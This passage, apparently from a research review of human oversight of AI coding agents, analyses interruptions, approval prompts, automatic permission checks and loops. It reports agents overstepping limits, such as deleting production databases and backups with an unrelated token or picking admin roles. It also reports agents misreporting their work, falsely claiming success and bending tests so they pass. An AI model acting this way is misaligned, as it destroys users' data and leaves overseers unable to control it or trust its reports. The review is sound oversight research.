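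The difference could also come from particular products. Claude Code accounts for about 80% of the CLI sessions, and the logs don't identify the agent in about 71% of the IDE sessions. The software around a model can greatly affect how often it takes unauthorised actions. Qu and colleagues found them in 1.1% of runs when Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in an agent called OpenHands and in 27.7% when it ran in Claude Code. It is unclear how widely that ranking holds, because *SNARE* (2026), which generated tasks designed to provoke unauthorised actions, found its highest rate, 57.20%, in OpenHands with a different model. Neither experiment included IDE agents, so they don't explain this gap.

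Differences between the two data sources explain only part of the gap. When the researchers used only the SpecStory logs, which include both kinds of agent, the CLI share fell from 49.49% to 44.75%, so about three-quarters of the gap remained. Timing probably contributes too, because the CLI sessions are more recent and broken instructions became a larger share of complaints over time in both settings. A fairer comparison would use sessions from the same months and divide the number of broken rules by the number of rules developers stated.

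## Destructive and unauthorised commands

A developer can discard an unwanted refactoring with one Git command, but Git can't restore a deleted database or take back a published release. A command can be destructive, unauthorised or both. Deleting a test database destroys data, but the developer may have asked for it. An agent that opens a password file without permission has done something unauthorised without destroying anything. Commands that are both are the worst case, because a developer who didn't expect a deletion had no reason to make a backup first.

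In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 62% of developers were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, and 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

### What makes a command hard to undo

A command is hard to undo when no copy of the earlier state survives, or when its effects have reached people or systems the developer doesn't control.

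| Command | Why it is hard to undo | What may still help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting files through the shell | Claude Code's checkpoints don't cover shell commands, and Git holds only committed work | A backup of the whole machine |
| Rewriting Git history | The shared branch no longer contains the old commits, and uncommitted work may be gone too | A colleague's copy of the repository |
| Deleting or altering a database | Data entered since the last backup exists nowhere else, and the deletion may take the backups with it | A backup in a separate account |
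| Deleting or replacing cloud resources | Rebuilding them from their configuration produces empty ones | A copy that the cloud provider kept |
| Publishing a release or sending out data | Other people may already have downloaded it | A corrected release, or new passwords if the old ones leaked |

Developers' requests often don't make clear which version of a command they want. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent searched the shared server for branches matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, where a mistake would have affected nobody else.

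### How often agents cause lasting damage

Lasting damage is rare in public session logs. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the LLM judge found hard-to-reverse damage in 11 of 16,118 episodes, or 0.07%. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build, and in 90.50% the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. These episodes are complaints, usually made after a turn has ended, so the figures don't measure how often developers stopped a dangerous command in time.

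Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one per 1,900 sessions. At that rate, a developer who starts five sessions every working day would encounter one about every year and a half. The true rate could be several times higher or lower, because the judge was least accurate when labelling severity. In the 500-session repeat with Claude Opus 4.8, hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes, which is reassuring but would allow a rate far above 0.07%. A company whose agents can reach customer data also has more to lose than most of the public projects in these logs.

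Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls on its public API, through which other companies build on its models, and judged 0.8% of them, about 8,000, irreversible. This figure includes irreversible actions whether or not they did harm, so it measures something different from the 0.07%, which is a share of complaints. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which may have been what the customer needed. Only about half of the calls came from software engineering, and some of the actions may have been simulations.

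Whether a developer can repair the damage depends largely on where it occurs. The percentages in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* imply the following counts.

| Where the damage fell | Episodes with damage | Of these, hard to reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The code for the task | 1,040 | 1 |
| Other project files or Git history | 254 | 4 |
| The developer's environment or configuration | 29 | 1 |
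| External state, such as a cloud service | 49 | 5 |

About one in ten cases of external damage was hard to reverse, compared with one in a thousand cases of damage to the code itself. The counts in the last column are small, but the difference is large and plausible, since developers keep their code in Git and have nothing similar for a cloud account.

External state accounts for 7.82% of the damaging episodes in CLI sessions and 1.60% of those in IDE sessions. That is about 34 episodes in 8,343 CLI sessions and 15 in 12,231 IDE sessions, or 4.1 and 1.2 per thousand sessions. The gap is probably partly because CLI sessions are longer and partly because developers give terminal agents deployment work.

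### Three incidents

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Alexey Grigorev describes losing the course platform he runs, DataTalks.Club, for a day. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent advised keeping the two sites separate, but he had it add the new one to the platform's existing setup to save $5 to $10 a month.

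That setup used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records the ones it manages in a state file. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing resources as missing and began to create a second set. He noticed a long list of new resources, stopped the agent and asked why it was creating so many. He cancelled the command after it had created some of them, then told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates.

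Meanwhile Grigorev fetched the Terraform folder from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the production resources. The agent then wrote that it would run "terraform destroy", because that would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev read this, found it logical and let the command run. At about 11 p.m. it removed the platform's database, its network and every backup he could see. He found out when he opened the course site and it was down. AWS found a copy that he couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

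Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but if the file had stayed missing, the destroy command would presumably have deleted only the duplicates. Production was at risk once the agent restored the old file, a step Grigorev hadn't noticed.

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its data much faster. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that in April 2026 an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage domain names and didn't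 know that it also permitted deletions.

The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's software required no confirmation. The volume held the production database and its backups. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, too late to stop the deletion. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the data was eventually recovered.

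Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, and it replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected. The reply, which Crane treats as a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it after the fact and may have produced a merely plausible explanation. The agent also cited a rule against destructive Git commands, which doesn't literally cover a storage volume. It is much clearer that nobody had asked for a deletion than why the agent carried one out.

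The third case comes from a session log in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. A developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent changed the Terraform configuration of her user pool (the set of accounts in AWS's sign-in service) in a way that made Terraform replace the pool, which destroyed existing user data. She objected in turn 21, and by turn 23 an error message showed that the agent's latest change would have deleted the pool again. She reverted the code and told the agent to stop implementing and only plan a recovery. The log doesn't show whether she got the data back.

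The judge labelled this a broken instruction, although the quoted messages contain no earlier rule against replacing the pool. According to the record, the agent should have inferred the rule once the data loss was visible. That is fair for the second attempt, but the first looks more like a misunderstanding of what Terraform would do.

### Why developers more often step in over wrong direction

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 34% of developers said they intervene because an agent is about to run a risky or destructive command, and 35% because it is about to modify files it shouldn't touch. Most of these interventions happen mid-run. Both figures are well below the 65% who intervene over a misunderstood task or wrong direction, but a third is still a lot for a problem that so rarely causes lasting damage. Developers were answering about commands that looked risky, most of which would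 probably have done little harm.

An agent can misunderstand any task, but it can destroy valuable data only if it has access to that data. Just 38% of the respondents worked with production systems.

Developers can also reject some dangerous commands at an approval prompt, before they run, which could help explain why such commands are not among Anthropic's five published reasons for interruptions. A developer who answers "No" to a prompt may not count that as an intervention when she fills in a survey.

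When no approval prompt appears, a developer may have only seconds to see the command, understand what it will do and press Escape before it finishes. Crane had no realistic chance of doing this, and pressing Escape may not cancel a request that another company's server has already received. Grigorev's first interruption worked better because Terraform was creating resources one after another and he could cancel the rest.

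Having time to intervene isn't always enough. At his second opportunity, the developer was paying attention and the agent had told him what it was about to run, but he didn't know that the state file had changed. Developers can spot a wrong direction by comparing the work with what they wanted, but to spot a destructive command they may have to know which database a setting points to, or what else a token can do.

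### What developers approve

An approval prompt lets developers stop a destructive command before it runs, but they approve nearly everything. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. That is close to the rough estimate of a third from SWE-chat's interruption markers, and it fits the suspicion that those markers include ordinary refusals.

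Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful developer would still approve 99.9% of commands. Comparing it with the approval rate for plans doesn't show it either, since a developer can reject a harmless plan because she prefers another approach.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

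The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they have answered so many. It could also partly reflect a difference between testers, since those who reached 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have been fast clickers to begin with. The testers also had no data of their own at stake. A developer who sees the name of her company's database in a prompt may well read it more carefully, so 13.6% is probably a pessimistic estimate for real projects.

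Developers' own accounts also suggest shallow review. In the survey, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, developers who inspected diffs approved destructive commands without close review less often.

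Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make developers much more careful. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents surely doesn't make anyone careless, so some unmeasured habit, such as delegating riskier work, probably explains part of the difference.

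Many developers have also reduced the number of permission prompts they see. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. As of June 2026, about half of active terminal users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

### Automatic permission checks

When auto mode's permission check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the developer. Anthropic describes three actions that the check blocked within the company. In one case, an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site. The third action would have shut down processes on about 2,000 groups of containers and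 deleted training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the distracted testers had approved and missed only six that they had refused. Together, the testers and auto mode would therefore have stopped 943 commands, just six more than auto mode alone.

Careful human review might add further protection. In an earlier test, the automatic check missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as having the user's consent. Grigorev's case could have been hard for the same reason, because he had asked the agent to delete other resources. Anthropic has strengthened the check since the test, but still recommends that developers personally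 review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is across all sessions. The comparison would also be misleading if the system flagged sessions in the two modes for different reasons, or if people chose manual approval for their riskiest work.

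Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that sells the product. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, agrees that asking people to approve every few steps won't keep them safe. He notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Similarly, Grigorev now runs every Terraform command himself and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and Crane wants hosting companies to offer tokens with narrower permissions.

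Auto mode also changes what an analyst can learn from the record. When the automatic check blocks a dangerous command that a developer would have refused, she may never notice, even though the agent made the same mistake as it would have if she had refused the command herself. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, finds at least one such block in about 10% of its sessions.

Those blocks can't all count as dangerous attempts. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, the check would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be justified. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, but false alarms will outnumber real catches whenever dangerous actions are rare enough. A team that switches to auto mode should expect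 fewer refusals by developers and more blocks by software, and neither change would show that its agents had become safer or more dangerous.

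## Slow runs, and stops where the agent was not at fault

Developers also interrupt agents that are doing the right work, because they are tired of waiting or already have what they need. Of the mid-run interruptions that Anthropic classified, 17% fell into the cluster "slow, hanging, or excessive", and another 19% were made for reasons that involved no complaint, such as a change in requirements.

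### How long turns last

Most turns end before anyone has time to become impatient.

| Data | Median turn | Long turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, late 2025 to early 2026 (Anthropic) | About 45 seconds | 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes |
| Claude Code in SWE-chat, January to September 2026 (Baumann and colleagues) | About 20 seconds | 90th percentile under 90 seconds, 99.9th percentile 55 minutes |
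| GitHub Copilot, June 2026 (Liu and colleagues) | 63 seconds | 90th percentile 6.5 minutes |

A developer who starts 50 turns every working day would have one longer than the 99.9th percentile, or one turn in a thousand, about every four weeks. Some people have long runs much more often. In the interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), one developer reported runs of 20 to 25 minutes for prototypes, and an advanced user reported 15 to 20 minutes.

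Turn length depends partly on how long the developer is willing to wait. A run that would have taken forty minutes counts as a five-minute turn if the developer presses Escape after five. The longest turns could therefore have grown because developers let the agent run longer, even if it worked no differently. Anthropic suggests growing trust as one explanation, since the increase was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out.

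### Where the time goes

In an ordinary Copilot turn, the developer is mostly waiting for the model. Liu and colleagues found that, excluding time when the developer is idle, model calls take 85.4% of session time and tools take 4.7%. The median model call lasts 5.3 seconds and the median tool call 0.17 seconds.

A few commands, however, run for minutes, which raises the mean tool call to 16.7 seconds, about 100 times the median. Terminal commands average 68 seconds and builds 78 seconds, although most finish within a few seconds. At 7.6 tool calls per turn, the average turn contains about 127 seconds of tool time, roughly a third of its 396 seconds, though this estimate is rough because some calls overlap. It is compatible with the 4.7% if that figure describes typical sessions, in which no command takes long. Developers who interrupt out of impatience are presumably reacting to the long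 waits, so slow commands probably cause more stops than the 4.7% suggests.

Some delays come from the product. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the harness has the model summarise it, which takes a median of 22% of that turn's time. The service also stores a processed copy of the conversation so the model doesn't have to process it all again. If the developer replies within two minutes, the service can typically reuse at least 95% of the prompt. After ten minutes it can typically reuse almost nothing, so the next turn may start more slowly.

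### What a slow run looks like in a log

Anthropic's cluster could contain at least five kinds of slow run, and the published figures don't divide the 17% among them.

| What is slow | What the log shows | Does it reflect the agent's judgment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model generates text slowly | Long gaps before the model's responses, with quick tool calls between them | Mostly no, unless the agent writes or reasons far more than the task needs |
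| A build or test suite takes long | One command that runs for minutes and would finish if left alone | Only if a smaller build or fewer tests would have been enough |
| A command never returns | A tool call with a start and no result | Often, because the agent chose how to run it |
| The agent repeats failed attempts | The same or similar calls, with the same error | Usually, unless the tool itself is broken |
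| The agent reads or checks too much | Successful calls that return nothing new | Yes, but an outsider can't easily tell which checks were needless |

An analyst can start with the last tool call before the interruption. If it has a result, the developer was waiting for the model. If it doesn't, the command was probably still running, and the analyst has to ask whether the agent needed to run it. In the billing session, the developer pressed Escape because the agent had started forty minutes of browser tests when she needed only the invoice tests. The tests ran at their normal speed, so the mistake was the agent's choice to run them all, though that could have been the right choice before a release.

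Some commands don't finish on their own. A local web server runs until someone stops it, and an installer may be waiting for a keypress that the agent can't provide. The agent could have avoided these stalls by starting the server in the background or setting the installer to accept its defaults. A lost network connection leaves the same gap in the log but isn't the agent's fault.

Liu and colleagues found that the 95th-percentile duration of failed terminal commands was 48 times that of successful ones. Commands that hang until they hit a time limit could explain this, but so could long test suites that fail near the end. The telemetry doesn't include the commands themselves, so the two are hard to tell apart. It evidently records whether the user cancelled a turn, because the researchers used this to predict how long a session would stay idle, but they don't report how often users cancelled.

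### Loops and repeated failures

An agent is in a loop when it repeats actions without getting closer to a result. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied loops at Meta, where thousands of developers use an agent inside VS Code. Signs of a loop included making the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row, repeatedly editing the same file, and reasoning at length without getting anywhere.

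An LLM classifier found loops in 5.21% of about 43,000 records of agent runs, and repeated tool failures that the agent didn't correct in 14.02%. These rates don't measure how often developers stopped the runs. The researchers required at least 80% of the classifier's detections to be correct, so up to a fifth of the reported loops may be false alarms.

Claude Opus 4.5 followed instructions better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but got into loops more often (3.59% against 2.18%), so a model can improve on one common complaint while getting worse on another. Developers may have given Opus harder tasks, which would explain some of the difference.

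A developer who interrupts an agent after repeated failures may be stopping a run that was about to succeed. Liu and colleagues put 9.1% of Copilot turns in a group marked by failures and retries. These turns had a median of 36 model calls, compared with 4.5 for all turns. At 5.3 seconds per call, that is about three minutes of waiting for the model alone. But when the researchers inspected individual turns, they saw agents run into failed builds and missing dependencies before reaching a solution.

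Looking at what the agent tries on each attempt helps to tell these cases apart. If each attempt produces a different error, the agent may be working through several problems. *IDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for IDE agents, describes a less promising pattern called thrashing, in which the agent alternates between fixes without measurable progress. In another pattern, none of the agent's edits take effect, so the developer sees a lot of activity but no change to the project.

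Meta also tested whether software could break loops before a developer had to. A second model checked the run at regular intervals and, if it found a problem, added a correction to the agent's context. For example, it would tell an agent that kept reopening an unchanged file to use the contents it had already read. Among 963 runs that received a single correction for a reasoning problem, an LLM judge found that 94% recovered. Recovery meant that the agent stopped the behavior and made progress over the next 15 steps, not that it finished the task. The 94% figure also favors the software because it excludes runs that needed several corrections, which had a recovery rate of about 80%.

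A 15-day experiment provides better evidence. Nanda and colleagues switched the corrections on for half of the traffic, and in that half engineers intervened significantly less often per session and sessions used fewer tokens. The software corrected ignored instructions and tool failures as well as loops, so the result doesn't show how many interventions were due to loops. It does suggest that developers had been stepping in over problems the same agent could fix after a reminder.

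### How often slowness leads to an interruption

Anthropic's figures allow an estimate of how many turns end because the developer found the agent slow:

slow stops per turn = share of interruptions due to slowness × interruption rate

If 17% of interruptions are to stop a slow run, new users, who interrupt 5% of turns, would stop one in about 0.85% of turns, or once in 118. Experienced users, who interrupt about 9% of turns, would do so in about 1.5%, or once in 65.

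Both results assume that the mix of reasons for interrupting doesn't change with experience, but Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown by experience. Experienced users may start longer tasks and have more waiting to do, or they may know which builds take ten minutes and let them run. If the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns came entirely from other reasons, stops for slowness would stay at 0.85% of turns and make up only about 9% of experienced users' interruptions.

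An average over all turns also understates how common these stops are in long turns, because nobody interrupts a ten-second turn for being slow. If all slow stops fell in the longest tenth of turns, an overall rate of 0.85% would mean that 8.5% of those long turns were stopped for being slow.

### What developers do while they wait

Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily at a large technology company for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026). Four were software engineers and the others were designers and researchers, so some of the waits were not for coding agents. Ten said they often watched the agent work, eleven switched to another work task, and seven turned to their phones or social media.

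Participants found it hard to choose between watching the agent and switching to something else because they couldn't predict the wait. One said that a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Watching sometimes helped, as when one participant saw that the agent was looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But most found the record of the agent's steps hard to follow, and one often missed the end of a run despite watching for it. Those who switched to something else often stayed away longer than they had intended.

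Only developers who are watching a run can interrupt it, so a team whose members work on something else during runs may record few stops for slowness even if its agent is slow. No published study seems to report how long developers wait before they interrupt a run. Researchers should be able to calculate this from SWE-chat's timestamps and interruption markers, at least for Claude Code.

Pu and colleagues also built a side chat that could read the main agent's run but not change it, and tested it with 16 people who were making a web application or a video. Participants spent less time away from the task and noticed decisions that their instructions had left open. They also reported a higher mental workload. Such a tool might lead to more redirections, since developers would notice more while there was still time to act.

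### Cost and usage limits

Little is known about how often developers stop a run because of cost. Neither Anthropic nor *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports what share of stops were due to cost.

A rough estimate suggests that one bad turn usually costs little. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, Baumann and colleagues found a median of 2.7 million tokens and $2.71 per 100 committed lines, or about a dollar per million tokens. Copilot turns with repeated failures make about 36 model calls of at least 80,000 tokens each, nearly 2.9 million in total. At that price, such a turn would cost about $3, compared with about 23 cents for a median Copilot turn. Prices vary between models and products, so these figures show only the order of magnitude. A professional developer probably won't interrupt a run over $3, but the cost may matter to someone who pays for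 her own usage or runs several agents at once.

Usage limits can force a change even when the developer is willing to pay. Liu and colleagues found that 6.4% of Copilot sessions switched to a different model, mostly after errors or because of rate limits. If the developer lets Copilot choose the model, it can switch automatically, so the session may continue after she hits a limit. A run that ends because of a limit shouldn't be counted as one the developer stopped. She may also interrupt a run that is going well because she wants to save her remaining allowance for another task, but the log will show only the interruption unless she gives her reason.

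### Stops that are not complaints

Suppose the billing developer asks why invoices show the wrong date. The agent finds the line that converts the time to UTC, mentions it and keeps reading files. She now knows what to change, so she presses Escape and edits the line herself. If success were measured by completed turns, this run would count as a failure, even though the agent gave her what she wanted sooner than expected.

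According to Anthropic, 7% of interruptions happen because the developer has enough help to continue alone. In another 7%, the developer wants to take the next step herself, such as testing by hand, deploying or committing. After the incidents with production databases, a developer may well want to run every deployment herself, however good the agent is.

Some of this 14% are probably hidden complaints. A developer who writes "I'll take it from here" may be satisfied or have given up. She may also take over the testing because the agent was slow. The three voluntary reasons together make up 19% of interruptions, or about 0.95% of new users' turns and 1.7% of experienced users' turns if the mix of reasons is the same for both groups.

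The third reason is a change in requirements, which accounts for 5% of interruptions. Developers probably don't interrupt the agent for most changes of mind, because they can put them in their next message. Baumann and colleagues identified a group of "mind changers", one of whom wanted to hide a command in a terminal program, then decided to remove it. This group accounts for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code and 8.0% of the others, or about 6.6% of all these sessions.

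Each session gets one label for its dominant pattern, so this figure can miss sessions in which a developer changed her mind. A developer who gives precise corrections throughout a session and changes the goal once will probably count as an "expert nitpicker". The figure could also include developers who finished one task and started another, because the instructions to the LLM judge favor "mind changer" when a session has several distinct goals and the goal changed.

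The lower rate in sessions where the agent writes nearly everything could mean that these developers are easier to satisfy, give vaguer instructions that leave less to contradict, or start a new session when they change direction. The labels don't show which explanation is right.

### How voluntary stops distort a measure of quality

Leaving out stops made for the three voluntary reasons would lower new users' interruption rate from 5% to about 4.1% and experienced users' rate from 9% to about 7.3%. Counting voluntary stops makes agents look worse, but it can change their ranking only if the share of these stops differs between teams.

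In an invented example, one team uses agent A to try out product ideas and another uses agent B to maintain an old system.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Interruptions | 90 | 70 |
| Of these, voluntary or due to changed requirements | 36 | 7 |
| Other interruptions | 54 | 63 |

Agent B has a lower total interruption rate than agent A, at 7% against 9%. Excluding voluntary stops, agent A has the lower rate, at 5.4% against 6.3%. The gap in the total rates is mostly due to people changing their minds more often when they are trying out ideas.

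The same problem affects SWE-chat's success scores. An LLM judge rated each session from 0 to 100, instructed to weigh the ending heavily and to treat an abrupt stop in mid-task as a bad sign. A developer who gets her answer, presses Escape and closes the program leaves a record very similar to that of a developer who gives up. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the scores could help train models. Training on them without checking the endings could penalize a model for giving a useful answer early.

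The treatment of missing sessions can matter even more. SWE-chat doesn't capture sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely, so its mean score of 73.2 is probably too high. The researchers calculated what would happen if such sessions existed and all scored zero. If they made up 20% of the total, the mean would fall to 58.6. But some of those developers may have dropped the work because they no longer needed the feature. If *a* is the share of abandoned sessions, *f* is the share of those that were real failures, and the rest would have scored the average, then

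adjusted mean = 73.2 × (1 − *a* × *f*)

When *a* is 20% and *f* is one half, the mean is 65.9, more than seven points higher than it would be if every abandoned session counted as a failure.

Removing every stop that looks voluntary would create the opposite error, because an agent that frustrates developers into finishing the work themselves would look better than it is. An analyst can calculate the rate with and without the doubtful cases and see whether the conclusion holds. The developer's next action can settle some of these cases. If she commits the agent's edits right after pressing Escape, she probably stopped because she had enough help. That explanation is unlikely if she reverts them.

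## Correcting, taking over or abandoning a run

A developer who has stopped a coding agent, or found a fault in its finished work, has to decide what to do next. The options differ mainly in how much of the agent's work and context she keeps.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the agent and continue | The agent keeps its sound edits and what it has learned about the project | The failed attempt stays in the context, and the agent may build on it |
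| Return to an earlier state | The bad edits disappear, along with the reasoning behind them if she also rolls back the conversation | Good edits made since then disappear too, and the effects of shell commands remain |
| Start a new session | The agent works from a short context without the earlier confusion | It has to read the project again, and she has to repeat her instructions |
| Finish by hand | A small repair can take less time than an explanation | She has to understand code she didn't write |
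| Drop the task | She spends no more time on something that may not be worth it | She gets nothing for the time already spent |

Whether a developer corrects the agent or finishes by hand depends largely on how many corrections she expects to need. Suppose each correction takes five minutes to write and check, and a repair by hand takes fifteen. If each correction has an even chance of working, correcting the agent takes ten minutes on average (5 / 0.5), which is faster than the repair by hand. If the chance is one in five, the average rises to 25 minutes. These numbers are invented, and she won't know the real chance, but two failed corrections of the same fault are a good reason to lower her estimate.

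In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 38% of developers said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves, and 37% said they often restart sessions that have become too long or confused.

### How 19 developers handled imperfect work

In early 2025, Kumar and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers work on 33 open issues in projects they already knew. The developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much weaker than today's models. They dropped four issues for outside reasons, such as doubts that an issue was valid, and solved 16 of the other 29 to their own satisfaction.

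Participants mostly corrected the agent and continued. Of the prompts that asked for code changes, 52% asked the agent to refine an earlier change. They rejected changes 10% of the time, returned to an earlier checkpoint in 15% of issues, and interrupted the agent mid-run in 11% of prompts.

| What the developer did | Issues solved when she did | Issues solved when she didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
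| Split the issue into steps instead of handing it over whole | 83% | 38% |
| Asked the agent to refine its code | 68% | 30% |
| Gave the agent expert knowledge of the project | 64% | 29% |
| Wrote or edited some code by hand | 79% | 33% |
| Debugged or tested by hand | 53% | 60% |

The 68% follows from the other published figures. The table suggests that developers do better when they correct the agent in small steps and repair some of the code themselves. Most of these repairs were small. In 10 of the 14 issues where participants wrote code, they only edited the agent's suggestions.

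However, participants chose their own way of working. Someone who understands an issue well can split it into steps more easily, but would probably also be more likely to solve it without splitting it. Developers are also more likely to edit a fix by hand when it is nearly finished than when it is hopeless, so success may explain some of the manual work. With only 29 issues, a few different outcomes would change these percentages a lot.

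The study provides little evidence of how often developers give up on an agent. Some pilot participants stopped using it altogether once they began editing by hand, so the researchers told later participants to try the agent for everything and make only small changes themselves. Without that instruction, participants would probably have taken over or abandoned more runs. One participant warned that repeatedly asking the agent to fix a mistaken approach can waste time, and recommended going back to an earlier point or explaining the task in more detail.

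### Changing the goal in mid-task

Correcting an agent and continuing the run works only if the agent can combine the new instruction with the work it has already done. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with InterruptBench, a benchmark of web navigation tasks such as planning a route or using an online shop. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about coding.

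In each of the benchmark's 165 tasks, the agent starts from a request that is incomplete, wrong or too restrictive. The user then sends a message that adds, corrects or withdraws a detail, by default at the point where an uninterrupted run would be 60% complete. The agent continues from the page it has reached.

When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% when it never received the message. Mistral Large 3 completed about 22% with the message. Most successes came within ten actions of the message. When an agent succeeded both with and without the message, it took slightly fewer actions on average after receiving it, which suggests that the agent reused its earlier work.

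A separate test spread the missing details over up to three messages. Opus completed 5% of tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Every message contained something the agent needed to know, so this doesn't show that frequent interruptions help. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed one task fewer with three messages than with two (20.61%, down from 21.21%), which is weak evidence for Zou and colleagues' suggestion that later updates can interfere with earlier ones.

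In one of their examples, an agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. A coding agent could presumably make the same kind of mistake by agreeing to a new requirement but leaving an old setting in a configuration file. A developer who changes the goal should therefore check the files, even if the agent's reply sounds right.

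### Faulty code and false reports of success

Many corrections begin after the agent has declared the work finished. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, an LLM judge found faulty code in 17.82% of episodes (about 2,870) and a false or inaccurate report by the agent about its own work in 22.58% (about 3,640). An episode can have both problems, and they occur in the same session 1.2 times as often as they would by chance. These figures count complaints, so they don't measure interruptions during a run.

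In faulty-code episodes, the agent attempted the right task but implemented it incorrectly. A quarter of these episodes damaged the project, for example by breaking the build, and they account for about half of all damaging episodes in the study. The developer usually has something specific to send back, such as an error message or a failed test, so correcting the agent and continuing is a reasonable first choice.

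A false report can be harder to deal with. Agents said interface features worked when the developer could immediately see that they didn't, or that an upload or deployment had succeeded when it hadn't. In 27.56% of these episodes, the agent had also broken an instruction, typically by reporting a condition as met when something was visibly missing.

A developer who catches an agent in one false report has reason to check its accurate reports too. In the survey, 41% often saw agents claim to be finished when parts were missing or broken, and 57% found it very or extremely demanding to deal with uncertainty about whether output was correct and complete. An agent can also lose a developer's trust by agreeing with every complaint. One of Kumar and colleagues' participants lost confidence because the agent would revert a change as soon as he called it wrong.

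An agent can report a failed step as complete without mentioning any problem. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build on their own code over many steps, agents did this in 52% of failed steps. Since 65% of all steps failed the benchmark's automated checks, about a third of all steps ended with such a false report.

One reason developers correct, take over or abandon a run is that the agent's own tests can contain the same misunderstanding as its code. In one run, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments in an email command to match a test it had written, although a specification in its workspace gave the correct order. A developer who hears that all tests pass should therefore ask who wrote them and what they check the code against.

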